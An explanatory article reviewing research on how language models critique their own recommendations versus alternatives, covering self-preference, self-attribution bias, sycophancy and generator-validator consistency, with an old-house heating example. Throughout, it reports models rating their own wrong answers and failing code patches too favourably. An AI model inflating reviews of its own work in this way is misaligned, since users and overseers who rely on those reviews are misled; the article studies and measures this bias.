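# How language models judge their own recommendations and the alternatives to them

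## Ways of asking a model to judge an option

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Such models run chat assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people ask what car to buy, how to repair a piece of code or which treatment to raise with a doctor. The models can also judge options. A user can ask for the weaknesses of a recommendation the model has just made, and companies use models to grade other models' answers or to review code before anyone runs it. Researchers call a model that produces an option a generator and a model that judges one an evaluator. One model often does both jobs, sometimes in the same conversation.

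A model asked to criticise an option it has just recommended might treat it more gently than a rival option from elsewhere. It might also drop its own advice too readily once the user sounds sceptical. Several lines of research are relevant, but they use different tasks, and the effects they report vary by task. Most measure ratings, choices or errors found. Few compare the content of written criticisms, which is what a person asking for advice reads.

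### Turns and context

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, or turns, each with a role. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* lists three common roles: "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's, and "system" for general directives, which usually come first. Before the model runs, the software converts this list into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model works with. Special markers typically show where one speaker stops and another starts. For many models, a final marker opens a new assistant message, which the model then writes. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

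The context is all the text the model can see when it writes its next message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, describes an interface that by default keeps no record between requests, so the developer's program resends the whole history each time. If a user asks "What is wrong with your recommendation?", the model receives the original question, its own answer with every argument in it, and the new question as one text. Its earlier arguments are therefore in the context when it writes the criticism, though they won't necessarily soften it.

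This arrangement gives experimenters a good deal of control. They can send an identical history several times with a different last message, so that two requests branch off from exactly the same past. They can also rewrite the past. Earlier assistant messages need not come from the model at all, as Anthropic points out, and a researcher can put another model's text, or a person's, in the place where the model's own reply would stand. (Newer Claude models reject a half-written assistant message at the very end of the list. Complete ones further up remain possible.)

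*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) varies where a text came from independently of where it appears in the conversation. In on-policy evaluation, a model judges output it has just produced. In off-policy evaluation, it judges output from elsewhere, such as another model, a human author or a fixed test set. The paper places the text in one of three ways. The text appears in a user turn at the start of a new context (the neutral format), it appears in an earlier assistant turn and the user then asks for a rating, or the model produces and rates it within one reply. A researcher can also leave the text in a user turn and state outright who wrote it, with a phrase such as "you wrote this".

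A fresh conversation here means a new context that contains the option to be judged but not the exchange that produced it. The option's text can be exactly the same as in the original conversation.

### One old house, two heating systems

One example illustrates all of these effects. A user describes an old house with thick walls, little insulation and small radiators, and asks which heating system suits it. The model recommends a heat pump, which draws heat from the outside air, and explains why. Separately, perhaps from another model, the user gets a second proposal, a new gas boiler. The user wants to know the weaknesses of each option and can ask in four ways.

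- In the original conversation, the user asks for the weaknesses of the heat pump straight after the recommendation.
- In a copy of that same conversation, the user pastes in the boiler proposal and asks for its weaknesses instead.
- In a fresh conversation, the user pastes in the description of the house and the heat pump proposal, gives no author, and asks for weaknesses.
- In another fresh conversation, the user does the same with the boiler proposal.

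Using a separate copy of the conversation for each option keeps one critique from influencing the other. If the user asked about both options one after the other in the same conversation, the critique of the heat pump would be in the context when the model critiqued the boiler, and the model might match the first critique's tone or just fill in what it had left out.

Suppose the user tries only the original conversation, and the model judges the boiler to be much worse. This result would not support the conclusion that the model is protecting its own advice, for several reasons.

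A model may score its own recommendation above the alternatives because the recommendation is better, so a raw gap between the scores can reflect an accurate judgement. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a shared pool of 200, and every model then scored every set with no indication of who had picked it. One of them, Kimi K2.6, gave its own sets an average of 4.88 on a seven-point scale and the other models' sets 3.79, the largest gap in a model's own favour in the study. But nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's sets among the best. Models that picked poorly tended to get low scores from most judges, including themselves.

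The recommended option also appears alongside the arguments for it. The heat pump came with several paragraphs of reasons, some of which may answer objections in advance, while the boiler proposal may be a single line. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, perhaps the closest published study to the heating example, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) asked models to recommend a car and later had the same model compare that car with one mentioned in an online forum. They removed the explanation to keep the first answer's arguments out of the comparison, and showed only the two names next to the user's full request. The options were still not quite equal, because forum users often gave less specific names than the models did. Comparing a heat pump of a stated make and output with "a gas boiler" would have the same problem.

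The order of the options can matter too, and in the original conversation the model's own option always comes first. Hallak and colleagues showed each pair of cars in both orders. Llama-8B, the smallest model they tested, chose whichever car came first, in both orders, in 94 of 367 trials (about a quarter). Their headline figures therefore count a preference for the forum's car only when the model chose that car in both orders.

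The wording of the question may also affect the judgement, though how much seems to depend on the set-up. "What is wrong with your recommendation?" presupposes a fault and attributes the recommendation to the model, whereas "what should I watch out for?" invites a few mild caveats. Khullar and colleagues tried several neutral phrasings, including an instruction to judge objectively and a note that another model had written the item, and saw only minor changes. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, report that adding just "to you" to the prompt could considerably change the bias they were measuring. The quality a user asks about may matter as well. In a follow-up experiment with research proposals, Chae and colleagues found that labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its scores for novelty and excitement but lowered its score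 for feasibility. Asking about "practical problems" might therefore shift the judgement in the opposite direction from asking for an overall verdict.

### A comparison that removes the difference in quality

Using the four versions together avoids the most serious of these problems, which is that one option may deserve harsher criticism. In the example below, which uses invented scores, an independent reader grades the severity of each critique from 0 to 10 (most severe).

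| Option criticised | Original conversation | Fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gas boiler (alternative) | 5.5 | 5 |
| Heat pump (own recommendation) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Alternative minus own | 3 | 1 |

The effect of the original conversation is the difference between the two entries in the bottom row:

effect = (severity for alternative − severity for own, original conversation) − (severity for alternative − severity for own, fresh conversation)

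With these numbers, the result is 3 − 1, or 2 points. The model criticises the boiler one point more harshly even in fresh conversations, so that point is not evidence of loyalty to earlier advice. The other two points appear only when the critique follows the recommendation.

The formula cancels out the quality of the options. Assume each fresh score measures how severely the model judges an option on its merits, with *b* for the boiler and *h* for the heat pump. If the original conversation adds *x* to the boiler's score and *y* to the heat pump's, the formula gives (*b* + *x*) − (*h* + *y*) − (*b* − *h*), which is *x* − *y*. The formula also cancels out any general change of tone. If the model is milder in longer conversations, *x* and *y* fall by the same amount and their difference doesn't change.

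In the table *x* is +0.5 and *y* is −1.5, so most of the invented effect comes from gentler treatment of the heat pump and a smaller part from harsher treatment of the boiler. The total alone would not show this. The distinction might matter to a user, because a softened critique of the product they are likely to buy is probably more dangerous than an exaggerated critique of the runner-up. Chae and colleagues split the effect in the same way, by comparing each labelled score with the unlabelled one, and find that models differ in which labelled score shifts.

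*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) uses the same subtraction for a related purpose. The researchers asked models questions with a fixed set of answers, such as which of two latitudes belongs to a given city, and then asked for a final answer. In some runs the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx". Models sometimes switched even with the answer hidden and no new information, because their output varies at random and because small changes in a prompt can change a close decision. The researchers use those runs as a baseline, subtracting the average change in confidence there from the change when the answer is visible. The same randomness affects the heating example, so each version would need more than one critique. Chae and colleagues had each judge score each set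 three times under every condition.

For the formula to work, the fresh conversations must include everything relevant from the original one, such as the state of the insulation and the user's budget. Otherwise the critiques differ because the facts differ. Both proposals must also keep their exact wording. Scores near the ends of the scale cause problems too, because a boiler critique that already scores 9.5 for harshness can't score much higher. Fresh conversations can also add a bias of their own, since an option that the user pastes in may look like the user's favourite and could get a kinder critique as a result. A neutral phrase about where both proposals came from would help.

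A model may favour proposals written the way it writes them, even in fresh conversations. That preference would then be part of the one-point gap, and the formula would subtract it, though a researcher might want to keep it. Detecting it requires outside judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank that the answer's own author gives it. For example, if outsiders ranked an answer third on average and its author ranked it second, the bias would be +1. The answer's quality cancels out because everyone ranks the same answer. For the old house, a few other models could criticise the same two proposals in fresh conversations. If they also found the boiler one point worse, there would be little reason to suspect favouritism in that point.

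### Five effects and one ambiguous term

A two-point difference would show that the original conversation matters, but not why. Researchers have named several possible causes, and they do not always use the names the same way.

Self-preference is a tendency to favour one's own output over other outputs when comparing or scoring them. It can occur without any visible history, and it is hard to distinguish from a correct verdict or plain uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines it as how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from a model of about the same ability. Subtracting the second rate from the first removes the errors a confused judge makes on hard questions regardless of who wrote the answers.

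Self-preference involves at least two outputs, while self-attribution bias involves only one. The model rates the same heat pump proposal more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own work. Khullar and colleagues note that a strong model can have good reason to prefer its own outputs, because they may be better. It is hard to think of a good reason to give the same text two different scores.

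Kumaran and colleagues measure choice-supportive bias by how much more confident a model becomes in an option, and how much more often it keeps that option, because it can see that it chose it earlier. Zhuang and colleagues stay closer to the older meaning in psychology, where the term describes people who credit the option they chose with more good features, and the one they rejected with more bad ones, than the facts support.

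Anchoring occurs when a number or answer seen earlier pulls a later judgement towards it, whoever supplied it. If the first reply said the heat pump would cost £12,000, a later estimate might stay close to that figure, and might stay just as close if the user had typed it. Khullar and colleagues describe a way to tell anchoring from attachment to a choice. In a multiple-choice task, the model rates every option, picks one, and rates them all again, and the researchers compare its real pick with the other options presented in the same position. If that position raises every option's rating equally, the cause is anchoring or position, but if the real pick's rating rises more than the others, the model's own choice explains part of the rise.

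Sycophancy is a shift towards what the user seems to believe or want, without good reason. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) study it by presenting the same disagreement both as a user's objection in a follow-up turn and as two answers side by side for the model to judge. In the heating example, sycophancy could work against the other effects. The model may take "What is wrong with your recommendation?" as a sign of doubt, and if it leans towards the user, it would then judge the heat pump more harshly. A measured effect of zero could therefore mean either that there were no effects or that two sizeable ones cancelled out.

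"Self-consistency" has two unrelated meanings. It can mean agreement between a model's outputs, as when Hallak and colleagues check whether a model that recommends one car still prefers it in a later comparison. It can also mean a technique in which software samples several answers to one question and takes the most common. This technique, more clearly called "sampling and voting", produces an answer and doesn't involve criticizing an earlier one.

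### What studies measure

Ratings are the easiest outcome to collect. Khullar and colleagues ask for a rating of an action's correctness or risk on a scale up to 10, and Chae and colleagues ask for ratings from 1 to 7 of a story's originality, coherence and two other qualities. A rating can show a small shift, but it doesn't show which objection the model dropped.

Asking the model to choose is closer to the decision the user will eventually have to make. Hallak and colleagues let the model pick either car, call them equal, reject both or say there isn't enough information. But a choice can miss changes in the model's judgment, since a model can score the heat pump two points lower than before and still pick it. Kumaran and colleagues detect finer differences by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, which measure its confidence without having to ask how confident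 it is.

Some studies count errors instead. *RealCritic* (2025) measures how often a wrong solution becomes right after criticism and correction, and how often a right one becomes wrong, both for a model's own solutions and for solutions from elsewhere. This works well for mathematics, but heating advice has no answer key. The recommendation of a heat pump may still be right even if there is a sound objection to it, for instance that it would need larger radiators.

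Experiments measure written objections less often than any other outcome, though many produce them. The models in the car study gave a reason of up to 120 words with each comparison, but only the letter they selected counted towards the result. Zhuang and colleagues came closer to measuring objections. They had a model choose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, and then explain the neutral traits of both. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from −5 to 5 for how favourable it was, and three of the researchers checked a sample of over 100 scores by hand before the main experiment. These scores do not show which drawbacks a model mentions and which it leaves out.

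Research on scientific peer review has produced more detailed scoring methods, although it compares models with human reviewers rather than a model's own option with an alternative. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) scores the depth of each weakness a reviewer raises. A bare claim scores 1, a claim with data scores 2, and a claim with data and an explanation of why the data matter scores 3. Support for that explanation raises the score to 4, and a rebuttal that deals with exceptions or counter-arguments raises it to 5. On this scale, "heat pumps are expensive" would score 1, while a critique that cites a price and explains why it is a problem for an owner who plans to sell within three years would score 3.

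A simpler measure is the number of weaknesses per strength, but it can hide differences in severity. In *PRAIB* (2026), human reviewers averaged 1.76 weaknesses per strength, GPT-5 1.44 and a DeepSeek model 0.84. The standard deviations differed far more than the averages, at 1.73 for the humans and 0.16 for DeepSeek, which kept almost the same balance whatever paper it was reviewing. Such a model might list four drawbacks for the heat pump and four for the boiler in all four versions of the request. A count would then show no effect, even if the heat pump's four were trivial in the original conversation and serious in the fresh one. Grading severity avoids this, provided phrases like "the system I recommended" are removed first and the grader does not know which version a critique came from.

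## Judging its own answers in a fresh conversation

The model may reject the heat pump proposal it wrote earlier when it sees it in a fresh conversation that names no author. That conversation contains no visible commitment to the proposal and no sceptical user, so neither can explain the change. Some researchers study whether a model endorses its own answer, and others study whether it favours that answer over somebody else's.

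### Generating an answer and validating it

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, use this example to introduce generator-validator consistency ("validator" is their word for an evaluator). Their definition has four parts:

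1. The generator query asks the model for an answer ("What is 7+8?").
2. The generator response is the answer the model gives (15).
3. The validator query puts that answer into a new prompt and asks the same model whether it is correct.
4. The validator response is yes or no.

In the simplest version, a pair counts as consistent if the model says yes, and the model's score is the percentage of consistent pairs. But a model can score 100% by saying yes to everything, for example by approving of every heating system and not just the heat pump it recommended.

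Li and colleagues fix the definition by adding randomness. For arithmetic, they randomly ask the generator for either a correct answer or a deliberately incorrect one. The pair is consistent only if the validator answers "true" when they asked for a correct answer and "false" when they asked for an incorrect one, so a validator that always says "true" is consistent about half the time. For tasks such as making a sentence funnier, the validator sees the original and the rewrite as options A and B, in random order, and has to pick the rewrite, so always answering "A" also scores about 50%.

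These results date from June 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time, GPT-4 75.8% and Alpaca-30B, a small open model, 59.9%. Consistency depended more on the task than on the model, with GPT-4 reaching 95.3% on factual questions but only 52.0%, close to chance, when it had to write in the voice of a persona whose beliefs clashed with the assignment.

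A low score doesn't show which of the two jobs went wrong. In one of the persona examples, a model playing an advocate of gun control wrote that the right to bear arms is critical. The validator then reasonably attributed the text to a supporter of that right. The pair counts as inconsistent, but the generator made the mistake. A high score doesn't show that the answers are correct either, since a model can make the same mistake in both jobs.

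Li and colleagues also found that they could train a model to be more consistent without being given the correct answers. They trained Alpaca-30B only on pairs in which the generator and validator agreed, which raised its consistency from 60% to about 93%. Its answers also got better and its verdicts more accurate, probably because an answer is more likely to be right when the generator and validator agree on it.

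### Valid answers that a model rarely gives

A yes-or-no test only covers answers the model produced, but it may almost never give some answers it would judge valid. When asked to name a noble gas, a model will answer "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though both are correct. Comparing how likely a model is to write an answer with how strongly it endorses that answer can therefore suggest a contradiction where none exists.

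Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this. They start from an idealised agent that is unsure which answers are valid but never gives an answer it believes to be wrong, unless someone asks for a wrong one. For any answer, let

- *V* be the probability the agent assigns to the answer being valid,
- *G* be the probability that it gives this answer when asked for a correct one, and
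- *G′* be the probability that it gives this answer when asked for an incorrect one.

The agent gives the answer as a correct one only if it believes the answer is valid, so *G* = *V* × *f*, where *f* is how often it picks this answer from those it considers valid. In the same way, *G′* = (1 − *V*) × *f′*, where *f′* is how often it picks this answer from those it considers wrong. Dividing one equation by the other gives

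*V* / (1 − *V*) = (*G* / *G′*) × (*f′* / *f*)

If a phrase is about equally common in both roles, *f* and *f′* are roughly equal and the last factor drops out. The odds the validator assigns to an answer should then match *G* / *G′*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart answers "heart attack" 60% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 2% of the time. When asked for a wrong answer, it gives them 0.3% and 0.01% of the time. The ratio is 200 for both terms, so a consistent validator should assign them the same odds, even though the generator is 30 times as likely to produce "heart attack".

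Real models are not agents of this kind, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily check whether *f* and *f′* are close. The correction still helps in practice. When Gemma-2-9b had to name members of categories, its generator and validator scores had a correlation of 0.32. Correcting the generator scores raised the correlation to about 0.5 without any training, so part of the apparent inconsistency arose only because some answers are more common than others.

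The researchers then trained models to rank pairs of answers the way their own validators did. In the category task, this raised the correlation to 0.74, about the same as an earlier method. The gain was larger for programming problems, where a bigger Gemma model reached 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. The validators did not become less accurate.

These tests are off-policy, because the models scored fixed sets of answers that mostly came from sources other than the models themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues do not show that the training improves the answer a model would give first, which is what matters to someone who asks for a single recommendation.

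### Recommending a car, then comparing it with another

Advice seldom has one correct answer, and a user is often considering another option already. The car study by Hallak and colleagues is closer to this situation. They sampled 150 requests for car advice from Reddit. Before any model answered, they chose as the alternative for each request the first car in the stored replies that they could match to a catalogue. Six models then each gave three recommendations per request, with some random variation so that the three could differ. The prompt included the date of the request and told the model to consider only cars available by then.

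Whenever a valid recommendation differed from the forum's car, the model compared the two in a fresh conversation, in both orders and with no hint of where either came from.

| Model | Eligible recommendations | Forum's car chosen in both orders | Forum's car chosen, share of all single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 402 | 26 (6.5%) | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 392 | 16 (4.1%) | 6.8% |
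| Llama-70B | 405 | 26 (6.4%) | 8.6% |
| Qwen-80B | 400 | 18 (4.5%) | 7.2% |
| Nemotron-49B | 317 | 13 (4.1%) | 11.0% |
| Llama-8B | 367 | 7 (1.9%) | 16.3% |

Five of the models chose their own recommended car in both orders in 78.5% to 85.8% of cases, while Llama-8B did so in only 59.1%. When neither car won both comparisons, either the model's choice had changed with the order or at least one comparison had produced no winner.

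Llama-8B's results show why each pair of cars needs to be presented in both orders. The model often picked whichever car came first, so if its own recommendation had always been first, those picks would have looked like a preference for its own recommendation. It looks like the model most willing to give up its recommendation when each comparison is counted separately, but the least willing when only cars that won in both orders are counted. Neither description fits well, given how often it picked the first car.

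Researchers combine the results from the two orders in different ways, and the choice affects the outcome. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict rule than Hallak and colleagues. If a model picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other, the winner counts. A tie is recorded only if the two verdicts conflict or both are ties. Other studies average the probabilities the model gives to each option across the two orders. Averaging cancels a constant pull towards the first position, but a model that finds two options equal and one that always picks the first both score 0.5.

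Random sampling does not explain all the changes of mind in the car study. Hallak and colleagues repeated the test for two models with the deliberate randomness switched off, and GPT-5.4 still chose the forum's car in both orders in 5.3% of cases, and Claude in 3.1%. The changes were concentrated in a few requests, though, with Llama-70B's 26 cases coming from only ten.

The study measures whether a model is consistent between recommending a car and comparing that car with another. It does not measure whether the advice was good, because nobody established which car suited the person better. The forum's car was a weak standard. In a larger set of car requests from the same study, the top-ranked suggestion came from a single comment 82% of the time, and the method for extracting names could pick up a car that someone mentioned only to criticise. When a model switched to the forum's car, its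 explanation sometimes relied on priorities the user had never stated.

The results do not show bias either. A model that has weighed a request sensibly and settled on one car should usually choose that car again, so a fair judge and a biased one could both keep their own pick 80% of the time. Telling them apart would require using outside judges or having each model compare another model's recommendation with the forum's car. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum summary of earlier self-preference research argued similarly that a model grading an answer to a subjective question in effect answers the question again, and that two answers from one model are more likely to match than answers from two different models.

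Hallak and colleagues repeated the test with 150 requests for laptop advice and two models. GPT-5.4 preferred the forum's laptop in both orders in 44 of 400 cases (11.0%), and Claude Opus 4.8 in 41 of 403 (10.2%). These are about twice the rates for cars, but the alternatives were an odd selection. MSI and Dell made 137 of the 150, and some came from retracted suggestions or comments with affiliate-style links, so the study can't show that models are less settled about laptops than about cars.

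### Recognising its own text, or finding it familiar

Self-preference is more than agreement between two tasks. If the fresh conversation does not reveal who wrote the answer, something in the text must cause the preference. Researchers have proposed two main explanations.

Models can sometimes recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), using summaries of 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each saw one of their own summaries next to one by another model or a person. In one task they had to pick the summary they had written, and in another they had to pick the better one. All three favoured their own summaries most strongly over human ones, which they also found easiest to tell from their own. Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its summaries from GPT-4's.

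This correlation could have many causes, so the researchers tested whether changing a model's ability to recognise its own text also changed its preference for that text. They trained copies of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at identifying their own summaries. Self-preference rose and fell with recognition, roughly in a straight line, even when they trained on one news collection and tested on the other. They also trained copies on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, to check that the link did not come from training in general. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as "initial evidence", which is appropriate because they studied only one type of writing.

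The other explanation does not require the model to recognise anything. Language models assign a probability to every token, and perplexity summarises how unexpected a whole text is to a particular model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ )

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to token *i*, given the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 2 if the model gave each token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gave each a quarter. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model because it wrote the text by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability.

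Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that models favour such familiar text whoever wrote it. They took pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one, and had models judge the same pairs. They then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. Most of the models favoured the low-perplexity reply more strongly than people did. Within a group, it made little difference for most models whether the judge had written one of the replies. On this account, a heat pump proposal by a different model would benefit just as much if its style matched the judge's. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test the idea on GPT-4 because they had no access to its perplexity values.

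GPT-4 nevertheless had the largest bias by their measure, which compares a model's verdicts with the human votes. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 pairs, and its verdict matched theirs in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. People preferred the other reply in 278 pairs, and GPT-4's verdict matched theirs in 118, or about 42%. The bias score is the difference between the two rates, 0.52.

This result is weaker evidence of self-preference than it looks, because GPT-4's replies had won 88% of these human votes. A judge that had only learned that replies of this type are usually better would also agree with people when GPT-4 won and disagree when it lost. The 278 losses may have been closer calls, too, on which any judge would make more mistakes.

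### When the model's own answer is better

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the same doubt applies to any strong model that prefers its own answers. Chen and colleagues address this doubt by using mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where they can check which answer is right. Eleven models each judged their own answers against those of the same seven other models.

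Models that were better at solving problems chose their own answers more often, and they were mostly right to. Chen and colleagues call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is correct, and harmful when it is wrong and the other is right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics answer and exactly one of the two answers was right, its own was the right one 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

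The two percentages are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge compares two answers, one of them its own, on each of 100 problems, and exactly one answer to each problem is right. The judge's own answer is right on 90 problems, and it picks its own on 88 of those. Its answer is wrong on the other 10, and it picks its own on 8 of those. Its legitimate share is 88 of the 96 times it chose itself, or 92%, while its harmful rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A user would notice a problem with this judge only when its advice was wrong, which would be rare.

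Even the harmful rate does not prove favouritism, since a confused judge might approve of a wrong answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeping the competing answer the same.

The paper applies this control to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies. Only 10.4% of the self-preference in them exceeded the control. On factual multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62% of its vote, only 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the excess fell from 36% to almost nothing. The larger Qwen models still showed a clear bias in several tasks, even with the control.

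The result reversed for the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues. When GPT-4's own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 gave it 18 to 23 percentage points less support than it gave similarly inferior summaries by other models. This is evidence against a simple preference for its own summaries, but it rests on 163 cases and on another model's judgment of which summaries were worse. It also doesn't affect the findings of the training experiments, because those measured how self-preference changed with recognition, not its initial size.

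The control also casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' report that models showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. With the control, step-by-step reasoning helped some models, but the Qwen models tended to become more biased.

For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) replaces the answer key with the majority vote of three models that are not under test. The vote is only as reliable as those models' judgments, and any bias they share, such as a preference for confident prose or a particular layout, will be counted as quality.

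### What newer models do

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much self-preference remains. Chae and colleagues found none on average in their experiment with sets of story ingredients. Before adjustment, seven of the ten models gave their own sets a higher average score than the others' sets. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model was at choosing ingredients, the researchers estimated that models scored their own sets 0.18 points higher on the seven-point scale. Nearly all of that difference came from two judges, both of which gave almost every set one of the same two scores. Without them, the difference was 0.003 points. Models judged their own sets slightly more harshly on originality.

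The effect averaged zero across models, but when Chae and colleagues let it vary by judge, it varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point. Some models may therefore favour their own sets and others undervalue them.

The experiment also bears on the familiarity explanation. Each model had recognisable habits in choosing ingredients, and a simple classifier could name the model behind a set 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Chae and colleagues argue that a model should find its own sets the most familiar and so prefer them, which it did not. This is good evidence that familiar *choices* are not enough. It is weaker evidence about familiar *wording*, because people had fixed the wording of every ingredient in advance, and wording is what perplexity mostly reflects. (Telling a judge that a set was its own did raise the score, but that depends on a label and not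 on anything in the text.)

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reaches a more troubling conclusion. Its judges received a list of yes-or-no criteria, many of which a computer could check, such as whether a reply avoided commas or a program passed a given test. For criteria that an answer had failed, the researchers measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

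For programming tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a ratio of 1.8, while one of the large Qwen models came out slightly below 1. GPT-5's ratio needs careful interpretation because its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. It rarely approved failed code from any model, and dividing by a very small rate can produce a large ratio. For example, wrongly passing 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would give a ratio of 20.

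The difference was not simply due to GPT-5's mistakes being harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly, GPT-5's ratio stayed around 14 among the hardest ones. Sorting this way is a coarser control than replacing one wrong answer with another on the same question, so it may not remove all of the difference in difficulty.

In a separate test of instruction-following, self-preference was considerably stronger when a judge compared two answers side by side than when it assessed each one alone. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for a model to pick out its own answer. In their data, the bias correlated more closely with a model's ability to recognise its own output than with perplexity, which favours the explanation of Panickssery and colleagues over that of Wataoka and colleagues. The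 bias also increased with output length, so recognition is unlikely to be the only cause.

The difference in material may explain the contrast with the story experiment. Sets of ready-made ingredients contain none of the model's own prose and no errors to overlook, while programs, written replies and a recommendation for a heating system contain both. However, the judges in the programming tests returned only verdicts, and Chae and colleagues analysed the scores but not the short justifications that came with them. Neither study can show whether a model would list fewer or milder weaknesses for its own proposal.

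Pombal and colleagues also tested medical conversations, which resemble ordinary advice more closely. Medical questions of tone and judgement have no answer key, so the researchers compared each judge with the majority vote of five models. GPT-5 scored its own replies about 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, after allowing for its general leniency. The two Llama models were less lenient towards their own failures than towards those of unrelated models, and the Claude models showed no sign of favouring themselves. Across all judges, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about factual accuracy.

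## Rating an earlier output as its own

If a user asks a model about weaknesses in a heat pump proposal straight after the model recommends it, the proposal is in an assistant turn. Self-attribution bias would lead the model to rate it more favourably than it would rate the same text in a fresh conversation, where it has only the text to judge by.

Khullar and colleagues published the main study of this shift in March 2026. They were interested in coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code with little supervision. Such an agent may review its own changes, and the review can determine whether they go into a product.

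### One patch in three positions

Their clearest test uses SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in open-source software. Each problem comes with tests that show whether a patch, or proposed code change, solves it. The researchers picked problems that a weaker model, Llama-70B, had failed to solve, to get plenty of plausible but wrong patches. A model wrote a patch for each problem, the tests checked whether it worked, and a model then rated its correctness out of ten in one of three formats. In the baseline format, the patch appears in a user turn of a new context. In the same-turn format, the model writes and rates the patch in one reply. In the previous-turn format, the user asks for the rating after an assistant turn that contains the patch.

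The scoring guide is the same each time. A 1 or 2 means the patch is fundamentally wrong, and a 9 or 10 means it should pass every test. The models also had to explain each rating briefly, but the analysis uses only the numbers. The previous-turn format most resembles a user asking a follow-up question about heating advice. The same-turn format resembles a model ending its advice with "I would give this option 9 out of 10".

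The study covers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced most of them. Khullar and colleagues count ten models but name eleven, and their ranking leaves out GPT-4o.

### When bad work gains more than good work

To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, the researchers used a statistic called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

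AUROC = P(passing patch rated higher) + ½ × P(both rated the same)

The AUROC was 0.99 at baseline, 0.89 for ratings given in the same turn and 0.92 for ratings given in the next turn. Perfect separation of passing and failing patches gives 1, and random ratings give about 0.5. For a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing patch, the baseline ratings are in the wrong order about 1% of the time, compared with about 11% for same-turn ratings and 8% for next-turn ratings.

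AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change it. The example below uses invented ratings for three passing and three failing patches.

| Ratings | Passing patches | Failing patches | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 7, 6, 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Every patch gains 3 points | 10, 9, 8 | 6, 5, 4 | 1 |
| Only failing patches gain 3 points | 7, 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 | 0.78 |

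A company that accepts every patch rated 5 or more makes no mistakes with the ratings in the first row. If all the ratings rise by 3, the company can raise its cut-off to 8 and still make no mistakes. In the third row, a cut-off of 5 accepts two failing patches, and a cut-off of 7 rejects those two but also two of the three good ones. No cut-off avoids mistakes in this row, because the ratings no longer contain the information the company needs.

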